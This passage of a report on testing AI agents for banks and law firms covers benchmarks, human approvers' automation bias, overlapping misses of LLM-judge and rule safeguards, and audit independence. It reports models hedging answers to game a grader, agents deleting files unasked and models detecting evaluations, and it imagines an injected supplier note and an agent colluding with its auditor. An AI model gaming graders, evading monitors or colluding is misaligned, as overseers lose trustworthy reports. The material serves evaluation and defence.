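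The best agent, running Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time on a single run. Over eight attempts, it passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once and 13.4% every time. With a uniform 24% chance of passing each task, it would have passed 89% at least once and almost none all eight times. It failed 63.3% of the tasks on every attempt and passed another 23.3% on some attempts but not others. Tasks in this last group are probably the most dangerous in practice, because a firm that saw the agent pass such a task once might wrongly conclude that it could do it reliably.

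The same runs illustrate the 3/n bound. Agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs, though they were never asked to, and 21 of those runs involved GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 deleted nothing in its 3,840 runs. If those runs were independent, its true deletion rate is probably below 0.08%. But they cover only 480 tasks, so if deletion depends entirely on the task, the bound is about 0.6%, which is higher than GPT-5.2's observed rate of 0.5%.

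### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured other parts of reliability that an average score doesn't show. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were.

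From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups, which are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their measure of consistent outcomes averages this quantity over the tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded:

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

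Reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy had risen much more. Most models handled broken tools well, but many gave different results when someone reworded the request. A bank could easily miss this sensitivity to wording because its testers, unlike its staff, tend to write instructions in one careful style. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would be right, but their ability to tell which answers were wrong had improved less consistently. A bank's agent needs that ability to request help at the right moments.

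The safety score is one minus the product of the chance of breaking a rule and the average severity of the breaches. An agent that commits a severe breach (weight 1) on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor breach (weight 0.25) on 4%. A bank should prefer the second. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but the separate safety score can hide them too, so the underlying counts are worth keeping. The most common breach was an incorrect charge or refund.

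These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and a language model judged the breaches. They don't give a failure rate for any agent in a bank, but a firm that has 300 test scenarios can copy the methods with very little extra work by rewording the scenarios and disabling tools.

### Agents on financial work

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) introduced an early test of agents on analysts' work, with 537 questions about company filings. The Decoder reported that the best model in the first results, OpenAI's o3, answered 48.3% correctly at an average cost of $3.69 per answer. By May 2026, the top score on *Finance Agent v1.1*, run by the company Vals AI, was 64.37%. Vals AI then replaced the benchmark with a harder one.

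Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests models on 450 private questions, three times each. Agents have to combine several filings, follow industry conventions and get the numbers almost exactly right. Each question has weighted checks, and an answer that fails a check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero. In June 2026 the best model scored 57.86% with partial credit, and no model got more than 46% of the questions completely right. Scores exceeded 70% on summaries and simple retrieval but reached only 23% on financial modelling and on comparisons with past acquisitions. LLM Reference's *Finance Agent v2* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 65.4% in October.

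For a bank, the results by category are more useful than the total. They would give much stronger support for using an agent to summarise earnings reports than for letting it value a takeover target. The results come from Vals AI's own harness, and *AgenticFinBench* (2026) suggests that the choice of harness matters a great deal.

NashNova Research built that benchmark from 230 real requests to financial assistants, mostly in Chinese, and tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Most requests have no single correct answer, so a language model scored each response against a list of criteria written for that request. A second step split the response into individual claims and checked whether the agent's record contained evidence for each claim and whether the claim was true.

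The two checks catch different faults. If a tool returns a wrong revenue figure and the agent repeats it, the claim is supported by the record but false. If an agent states a true figure from memory, an analyst who looks for the source will not find it. In *AgenticFinBench*, differences between harnesses explained 28.6% of the variation in how often agents made true claims without recorded evidence, while differences between models explained 8.8%. A supplier's result with one harness is therefore weak evidence about a bank's agent with another. Checking the facts also lowered the leading combination's score by 7.58 points and moved it to fourth place, so a well-organised answer with false figures can evidently score well on criteria alone.

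### Agents on legal work

Early tests of legal software focused on research questions. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. The tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without a legal database did so 43% of the time. The products and models have since changed, so these percentages are out of date, but a law firm can still use the same definition of failure in its own tests.

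Newer benchmarks test whether agents can produce finished documents. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. In each task, the agent receives an instruction and a client's file and must produce work for a lawyer to review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). LAB has 1,749 tasks in 24 practice areas, and an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion.

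Progress has been fast, from a low start. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* leaderboard lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.1%, GPT-5.5 at 4.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 9.4%. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon first, at 27.4%. Requiring a long document to pass every criterion is a severe test. If a memo had 40 criteria and an agent met each one 97% of the time, independently, only about 30% of its memos would pass. An agent with a low score may therefore still produce mostly useful work, but a lawyer has to find the part that is wrong.

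The same model scores 82.4% on APEX-Agents, a third of which is also legal work. A law firm that reads only that number could expect far too much from an agent that drafts long documents. The firm should look for the benchmark whose tasks and scoring best match what it claims about its own agent, and treat even that benchmark's score as a reason to test further.

| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | To get full credit | Best score found |
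|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2 | Questions on company filings | 450 in the private test | Pass every check; partial credit is possible | 65.4% with partial credit (October 2026) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 240 | Meet every criterion | 84.2% (November 2026) |
| Harvey LAB | Legal documents | 1,749 | Meet every criterion | 27.4% (November 2026) |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support under about 700 policy documents | 97 | Leave the bank's systems in the right state | 59.8% (November 2026) |

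τ³-Banking, from the software company Sierra, is perhaps the closest to an agent that acts inside a bank, because it checks what happened to the customer's account or dispute. Its best score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so it cannot rank the leading models, and it is far too small to show that any agent is safe at 10,000 cases a day.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Vidgen and colleagues asked experts who had not written the tasks to do 96 of them from scratch, and found a minor problem with the prompt, the criteria or the labels in 10%. Errors were much more common in τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' measured accuracy and made their confidence look better justified, because a wrong answer key makes an agent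 that is confident and right look overconfident.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an agent has made an error. Vals AI publishes a sample question about whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to its customers in 2020 or 2025. The answer key requires "no" for both years. The agent answered that the company as a whole owed nothing but some of its state plans did, and it cited a news report of $87.5 million in rebates in Missouri. It scored 60. If the report is right, the answer key is correct only for the company as a whole, and a careful analyst might have lost the same marks.

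Agents can also raise their scores without doing better work. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that models had begun to give several answers to questions that had only one. The grader looked for the right answer anywhere in the response, so hedging raised their scores. Mercor removed or withheld the affected scores. This probably explains why Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* later announced a new leader with 43.5%, even though Mercor says Gemini 3.5 Flash had once led with 49.6%.

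For version 1.1, Bennett and colleagues audited the tasks three times, kept 240, told the agents not to hedge and trained the grader to give hedged items zero. Claude Fable 5.1 then scored highest, at 68.6%. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, getting 56.3% of the tasks right in all four runs. Scores rose from earlier results partly because the tasks were clearer, so the rise does not purely reflect progress. The new grader also fails correct items more often than a simpler one did (8.0% against 5.3%).

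Most of these benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which raises the same worries as using one as a safeguard. Vidgen and colleagues' first grader agreed with 98.5% of 747 human judgements, but it checked short, specific criteria, which are easy to grade. The risk managers at Goel's workshop thought language models could judge summaries but were much less suited to judging an agent's decisions and logic. A bank that uses a language model as a grader should therefore compare its grades with human judgements on the bank's own cases.

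### What experiments show about human approvers

When an agent's claim depends on human approval, the approver is a safeguard and has a miss rate like any other. Psychologists call it automation bias when people tend to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

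Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes than inexperienced ones do, but they still miss too many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the AI's rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

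*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to office work of these. They gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with between 60% and 70% of those using it.

None of the participants was approving an agent's actions in a queue, and the experiments used older AI, so a bank can't assume the same percentages apply to its own reviewers. But in all three experiments, people did worse with a wrong suggestion than without one or with a correct one. It is therefore unsafe to assume that an analyst who can spot bad payments when working alone will spot them equally well after an agent has recommended approval. Reviewers may miss even more of the errors made by better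 agents, since people who rarely find an error have less reason to look for one.

### Approval times, edits and rejections

Hsu and colleagues propose several measures of whether approval is real. Most come from logs that the bank should already have.

| Measure | Sign of real review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Long or complicated cases take longer | The analyst leaves a case open during lunch |
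| Edit rate | Analysts correct facts, amounts or conclusions | Analysts only improve the wording |
| Rejection rate | It roughly matches the agent's known error rate | A very good agent leaves little to reject |
| What the screen displays | It names the account and the consequence | Analysts stop reading it |
| Second review of a sample | The second reviewer finds few missed errors | The second reviewer can see the first decision |

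Very short review times are the easiest to interpret, because nobody can read a 1,500-word case narrative in ten seconds. A reasonable time proves much less, since the log records how long the case was open, not what the analyst was looking at.

A bank needs to know how often the agent is wrong before it can interpret an analyst's rejection rate. Suppose an analyst has approved 500 recommendations in a row. If tests show that the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the bank should expect about ten bad recommendations among them, and the chance that there were none is about one in 24,000. The analyst is almost certainly missing errors. If the agent is wrong only 0.1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that all 500 were correct, and the bank can't tell from the same record whether the analyst is missing errors. A bank therefore learns less about its approvers from ordinary work as the agent becomes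 more accurate.

### Planting harmless errors

The bank can create the missing evidence by planting errors. Testers occasionally insert a materially wrong recommendation, such as a payment note with the wrong account number, which Hsu and colleagues call habituation testing. If the analyst approves it, the software blocks the action. The share of planted errors that analysts catch estimates how often they catch real ones. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

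Small samples limit this test too. An analyst who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. By the 3/n rule, even an analyst who catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 10% of errors.

The bank also has to decide how often to plant errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If a bank plants an error in every tenth case while the agent makes one in every 500, its analysts will probably be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate the share of errors they normally catch. But if the bank plants one in every 500, an analyst who reviews 200 cases a day would need 75 working days to see 30 of them.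 The bank could pool results from 20 analysts and finish in four days, although the average might not reveal one analyst who approves everything.

Planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones, which tend to be fluent and plausible. Testers can take mistakes the agent made before deployment and put them back into the queue. Hsu and colleagues want labour protections for approvers and safeguards against using the results to punish them. This is practical as well as fair, because analysts who fear the test may reject good recommendations to be safe or warn each other when a planted case appears.

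### When approval exists only in name

Suppose the alert agent makes 1,000 recommendations a day and gets 20 of them wrong. If the analysts catch 90% of the errors, two get through. If they catch 15%, 17 get through, and the bank is relying almost entirely on the agent, even if the software still requires an analyst to approve every case.

The agent then counts as T3, although it is still configured as T2. The bank can try to restore real review by giving analysts fewer cases or by making them enter their own answer before they see the agent's. Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing analysts to engage when a case meets particular hazard or regulatory triggers. If none of this works, the bank has to drop the claim that an analyst decides every alert and support a different claim.

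The new claim needs different tests, which measure whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long the person takes to respond and then to regain control of the case, what information the agent hands over, and what it does while it waits. The agent's own error rate also matters more. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

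Nobody has established how low a catch rate, or how short an approval time, should trigger the change. Hsu and colleagues say that the thresholds need field testing and that it is unknown whether planted errors predict how people respond to unusual real cases. Until then, a bank could avoid the argument over labels by multiplying the agent's error rate by the analysts' measured miss rate and judging whether the result is acceptable. The calculation works only if the error rate covers the same kinds of error as the planted ones.

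### Differences between the test and the real work

Test environments don't reproduce every condition an agent will meet in deployment. Participants in Goel's poll thought firms most underestimate the risk of failures that appear only in live, connected systems. Hsu and colleagues want every test result to come with a description of how the test differed from the real deployment in its tools, data, permissions and response times. This is harder when an outside supplier provides the agent, because the supplier may keep the record of the agent's steps and leave the bank with only the inputs and outputs. A firm can make the test more realistic by running the agent on live cases while people continue to do the work and nobody acts on the agent's output. This still wouldn't show how customers or other systems react to the agent.

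A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but the 3/n bound holds only if it behaves the same in tests as in real use. If an agent is careful only when it detects a test, 3,000 clean runs would be weak evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

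Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by using real past cases, with their typing errors and irrelevant attachments, instead of tidy invented ones. They can also compare how often the agent attempts prohibited actions in tests and in live work, where the blocking control logs every attempt. Hsu and colleagues list test recognition among their open questions. For the most serious actions, a limit in the payments platform is safer because it applies whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

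Scores depend on the version of both the agent and the benchmark. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its scores on APEX-Agents tasks are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, because it used an older snapshot of the software and each model's default reasoning effort, while the leaderboard uses the newest software and maximum effort. Vals AI runs its own improved version of Harvey's LAB and says that the results can't be compared with its earlier ones or with those in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which used 120 private tasks. A supplier that quotes a LAB score should have to state which version of the benchmark produced it.

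A bank that quickly retests its agent after a model update, running 300 new scenarios without a failure, can be fairly confident that the new failure rate is below 1%. But if the update tripled the rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, there is still a 41% chance that all 300 runs will succeed. At 10,000 payments a day, an undetected increase of that size would mean about 30 bad payments a day instead of 10.

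## Measured joint failures of safeguards and models

Testing an agent's safeguards one at a time doesn't show how often they miss the same problem. Researchers have recently measured joint failures directly in safeguards that check an agent's actions, panels of LLM judges and AI-written programs. None of the studies used payments or court filings, so their percentages don't carry over to a bank or law firm, but the patterns are fairly consistent across them.

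### Rules and judges checking the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) is the study closest to a bank's own safeguards. Yang tested five safeguards that each read an agent's proposed action and decide whether to allow it. One is a set of 174 fixed rules that match text patterns without using a model. The other four are LLM judges, three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and one from OpenAI.

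The test set contains 1,119 labelled actions. Of these, 560 are harmful commands and code that a safeguard should block, such as those that would destroy data or expose passwords. Every safeguard judged every action, so Yang could count the harmful actions that got past any combination of safeguards.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
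| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying the individual miss rates accurately predicts how many harmful actions get past both the rules and Opus, but almost five times as many as predicted get past the two judges, Opus and Haiku. Haiku is still worth having because it cuts the number that get past Opus from 59 to 29. The rules cut that number to 7.

### How many layers a stack is worth

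Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n_mult = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

P_joint is the joint miss rate, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would let through as many harmful actions as the real stack. For Haiku and Opus it is ln(29/560) / ln(59/560), or 1.32. For the rules and Opus it is 2.06, slightly more than two because they missed slightly fewer actions together than they would have if their misses were independent.

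The lowest possible score depends on the separate miss rates. A pair reaches it when the other layer also misses every action that the better layer misses. With equal miss rates, the minimum is 1. If one layer misses 50% and the other 5%, complete overlap gives a score of 1.62, which readers could easily mistake for partial independence. Yang calls this minimum a floor and reports it with each score.

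| Stack | Score, if escalation counts as a miss | Minimum for that score | Score, if escalation counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 1.21 to 1.57 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 1.80 to 2.13 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 1.79 |

A stack can score high and still let many harmful actions through. Two independent layers that each miss half of the harmful actions score 2, but together they miss a quarter, so a bank also needs to know the joint miss rate.

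A layer's accuracy when tested alone is also a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting escalations as misses). But the pack caught nothing new among the harmful actions that had got past any group of three judges. A crude blocklist caught a few of those actions, even though it missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own. A bank could likewise pay to improve a safeguard's test score without becoming any safer.

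### Does an escalation count as a catch?

A safeguard could allow an action, block it, or send it to a person for review. OpenAI's judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, and the other three safeguards sent between 2 and 17 each. The miss rate of OpenAI's judge is 1.4%, easily the lowest of the four, if actions sent for review count as caught, but 9.8%, which is ordinary among the four, if they count as missed.

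The choice also affects which safeguard a firm would buy next. Suppose it already has the three Claude judges.

| Stack | Harmful actions missed, if escalation counts as a catch | Harmful actions missed, if escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| The same three and OpenAI's judge | 5 | 19 |
| The same three and the rules | 4 | 4 |

The fourth judge looks almost as good as the rules if escalations count as catches, but the rules are much better if escalations count as misses. Yang found that this choice reversed five conclusions, and each time, counting escalations as catches favoured the judge that escalated most.

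The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show which count is right. A bank can avoid choosing between the counts by measuring how often its own reviewers catch escalated harmful actions. OpenAI's judge missed 8 harmful actions and escalated 47. If reviewers catch 90% of the escalated actions, about 13 of the 560 get through (2.3%), compared with about 48 (8.6%) if they catch 15%.

### Reasons for caution about the rules

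Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges fail independently. Seven joint misses are consistent with a true rate from 0.5% to 2.6%, so it could be nearly twice the predicted 1.4%. The test for independence required evidence that a miss by one layer changes the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed, mostly because there were too few joint misses to tell. All four passed a looser test, but so did two judges that clearly fail together, so passing that test does not establish independence.

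The rules were also much weaker on unfamiliar work. They missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two sets that their developers had used to tune or patch them, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in a third set, which covered cloud systems, software delivery and similar work that the rules weren't written for. The overall miss rate of 13.4% therefore depends on how many actions came from each set. On work like the third set, adding the rules to a judge would remove only about half of the judge's misses, even if the two missed actions independently.

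All three sets and the rules come from Yang's own project, AgentTrust. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Pairs of the rules and a judge scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Nobody in this study adapted the actions to defeat the safeguards, as a fraudster would, so a good score is no evidence of protection against a deliberate attack. The study also tested only rules that match text. A bank would more often use payment caps and lists of approved payees. These might do better because they don't depend on how someone words a request, but nobody has measured their overlap with LLM judges in this way.

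It is also unclear why the judges fail together. Hard cases explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. The rest might come from a shared cause or from difficulty that the measure did not capture.

### When the supplier serves a different model

Yang sent the actions to Claude Opus 5 in 112 batches, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the field in each call's record that names the model that answered. In another 12, the switch followed a refusal by Opus 5. The study doesn't explain why the supplier's system switched models.

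The switch affected the unfamiliar set more. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions there, compared with 32% in the set used to tune the rules. Anyone who recorded only the name of the requested model would have attributed Opus 4.8's results to Opus 5, especially on the unfamiliar set, where the rules were weakest. Yang had planned to analyse only the version that answered most often, but dropped the plan because it would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions. The rules showed little overlap with either version of Opus.

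Miss rates differed greatly between versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions. In a later run, the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21, but it raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Results also differed under the same version number. Earlier records labelled Sonnet 4.6, which came from a different test procedure, show only 6 false alarms.

The overlap between layers was more stable. In the later run, with fixed versions of all three Claude models, two judges were again worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. If this holds elsewhere, a bank should first measure the new model's own miss rate after a model update, because that is most likely to have changed.

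### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences to find out how many independent votes a real panel is worth. The judges decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander's correlation of 0.44 comes from rounding 2.18 to two. Across three other sets of questions, the panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 votes. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

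The panel got 72.0% of the answers right, about the same as its best member (71.8%). On the other three sets it did worse than its best member, by up to 6.5 percentage points. The panel decided by majority, so weaker judges could outvote the best one. In a stack where any layer can block an action, as in Yang's study, adding a judge can't increase misses, but it can add false alarms. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Using only the best judge is also difficult, because a firm needs a set of correct answers to identify it.

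Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that groups of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three of the four sets, so people share mistakes too, though fewer of them. All the tests used short questions with a few possible answers, and the overlap may differ for long legal documents.

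### The same wrong answers from different companies

Kohli's results are consistent with a much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covered 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

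Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for whether the models came from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves. A bank that replaces two mediocre reviewers with two excellent ones would therefore probably catch more errors, but the improvement would be smaller than the reviewers' separate miss rates suggest.

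Models sold under different brand names can also be similar. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. A reviewer that only approves or rejects payments can miss a bad one only by approving it, so two reviewers that both miss it always make the same mistake. The bank instead needs the joint miss rate, which is how often both reviewers miss a bad payment.

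A simulation of hiring in the same study comes closer to a real decision. Each of twenty simulated employers interviewed the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen model. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With real models, about 20% received none. Loan applicants could likewise be rejected by every bank, even if the banks used different models to screen them.

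### Programs that AI agents wrote

Two studies from 2026 re-examined whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests and were then run on a million further cases. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of those cases, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

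Programs written in different languages often failed on exactly the same cases. This happened in 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once. The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority, and no group failed more than 419 times. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173, so the gain from voting would look much smaller. Voting protects well against one very bad program, but it fails whenever two of the three programs make the same mistake.

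*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* is a larger study, covering twelve models, five programming languages and 224 problems. Among programs that had passed a basic check, single programs solved a problem without any error 88% of the time, and groups of five that voted did so 91% of the time. This improvement was 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Varying the prompts made almost no difference, and failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

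Yet the single-model groups solved more problems than the mixed groups, 94% against 91%. Strong models probably wrote more of the programs that passed the basic check, so more of the single-model groups came from them. A firm that adds a weaker model only for diversity could lower its overall reliability.

### Where a second vendor helped

In all these studies, models failed together more often than independence predicts. Changing the vendor or model reduced the overlap by different amounts.

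| Study | Measure | Same vendor or model | Different vendors or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Layers that two judges are worth (escalation counts as a miss) | 1.22 to 1.32 | 1.26 to 1.44 |
| Kohli | Correlation between two judges' errors | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Kim and colleagues | Agreement when both are wrong, 71 models | About 2 percentage points higher | Comparison group |
| *A Systematic Methodology* | Share of the possible gain from five programs | 24% | 44% |

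The benefit was largest for code, where the alternative was to use the same model five times, and small or absent for judges. The highest scores in the first row come from pairs that include OpenAI's judge, and Yang warns that a different test procedure may explain them. A judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had better records and scored 1.26 to 1.34 with the other judges, close to the score for two Claude models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. A second vendor may still be worth paying for as protection against an outage or a bad update.

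Combining judges with ordinary code looks more promising, but the direct evidence comes from one study of one kind of rule. A firm would need to check whether the result holds for its own rules.

### Measuring a firm's own stack

A firm can't work out its joint miss rate from separate test reports, because the reports don't show which cases each safeguard missed. The firm has to run all the safeguards on the same cases. A bank might use payments with altered account numbers, and a law firm might use briefs that cite a real judgment for a point it doesn't support.

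Live logs are not enough for this. If the first safeguard blocks a payment, the second never sees it, and nobody learns whether it would have caught the payment too. In the test, each safeguard should judge every case, including those that another has already stopped. For each case, the firm would record:

- each safeguard's answer, with escalations kept separate from blocks
- the version of the model that actually answered
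- the type of work, so that a good average can't hide a weak area
- what the human reviewer decides when a safeguard escalates the case

The reviewer's decisions would also help show whether the people who approve an agent's work miss the same cases as its AI judges, which none of these studies measured.

Test files should not contain hints about the answer. When Yang gave the DeepSeek judge a human-written description of each action, its misses on the unfamiliar set fell to zero, because the descriptions often revealed the answer. A bank that tests a judge on old fraud cases could get an equally inflated result if it leaves the investigators' notes in the files.

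A few hundred harmful cases are enough to detect a large overlap in what two reviewers miss. If each reviewer misses 10.5% of cases and their misses are independent, both would miss about 3 of 300 cases. With an overlap like that of Haiku and Opus, both would miss about 16. By the 3/n rule, showing that the joint miss rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmful cases with no joint misses, which is probably more cases than most firms have for any one type of fraud.

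The firm should also run harmless cases, because safeguards that make different mistakes together stop more harmless actions as well as more harmful ones. On 246 harmless actions, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms and shared only 6 of them, so a stack of the two would have stopped 28, or 11%. Someone has to review those 28, which leaves less time for the harmful cases.

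## How independent an audit is and what it can see

A firm that measures its own safeguards picks the test cases, runs the tests and keeps the records. A customer, insurer or regulator who relies on the results may want someone else to check them. Professional codes class an auditor as either independent or not, based on whether it has compromising financial interests or relationships. But an auditor that qualifies as independent could still miss what the agent missed if both run on the same model, or reach the wrong conclusion if someone has edited the logs.

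### Three grades and the lowest one

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three axes. The principal axis (P) covers who controls the auditor, the substrate axis (S) covers which technical components the auditor and agent share, and the evidence axis (E) covers who could have altered the records unnoticed.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What auditor and agent share (S) | Who could still alter the evidence unnoticed (E) |
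|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the log provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud host | A provider that invents records before they enter the log |
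| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component and no data path | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

g = min(P, S, E)

If a regulator appoints an auditor (P = 3) who uses the agent's own model (S = 0) to read the agent's own account of its work (E = 0), the audit gets grade 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that anyone who wants an undeserved good opinion has to compromise only one axis, since a captured auditor will sign anything and altered evidence can support any story.

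Their protocol has seven steps:

1. List the agents, tools, credentials and connected systems, including those of any AI auditor.
2. Map who deploys, pays, hosts and instructs each party, which gives P.
3. Record the models, tools, guardrails and hosting in use on both sides, which gives S.
4. Grade every record that the opinion depends on. E is the lowest of these grades.
5. Test the agent with attacks and difficult scenarios, from a different substrate.
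6. Have a named person, with authority to withhold the opinion, decide and sign.
7. Publish the opinion with all three grades.

If a supplier does not disclose what its system is built from, S cannot exceed 1. This rule is sensible because models sold under different brand names can be very similar, like the Google and Writer models that almost always chose the same wrong answers, though suppliers will probably object to it. Step 3 also has to cover the configuration actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and gave no warning.

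### Three audits of a procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an imagined agent that matches invoices with purchase orders and delivery receipts and flags any exceptions. They consider four faults:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress an exception.
- A duplicate invoice arrives with a different payee.
- An operator rewrites the log of exceptions afterwards.
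- The agent and an auditing agent secretly cooperate to suppress a finding.

In the weakest audit, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions. This audit scores (0, 0, 0) because nobody would find out if the agent missed a fault or if the log was changed.

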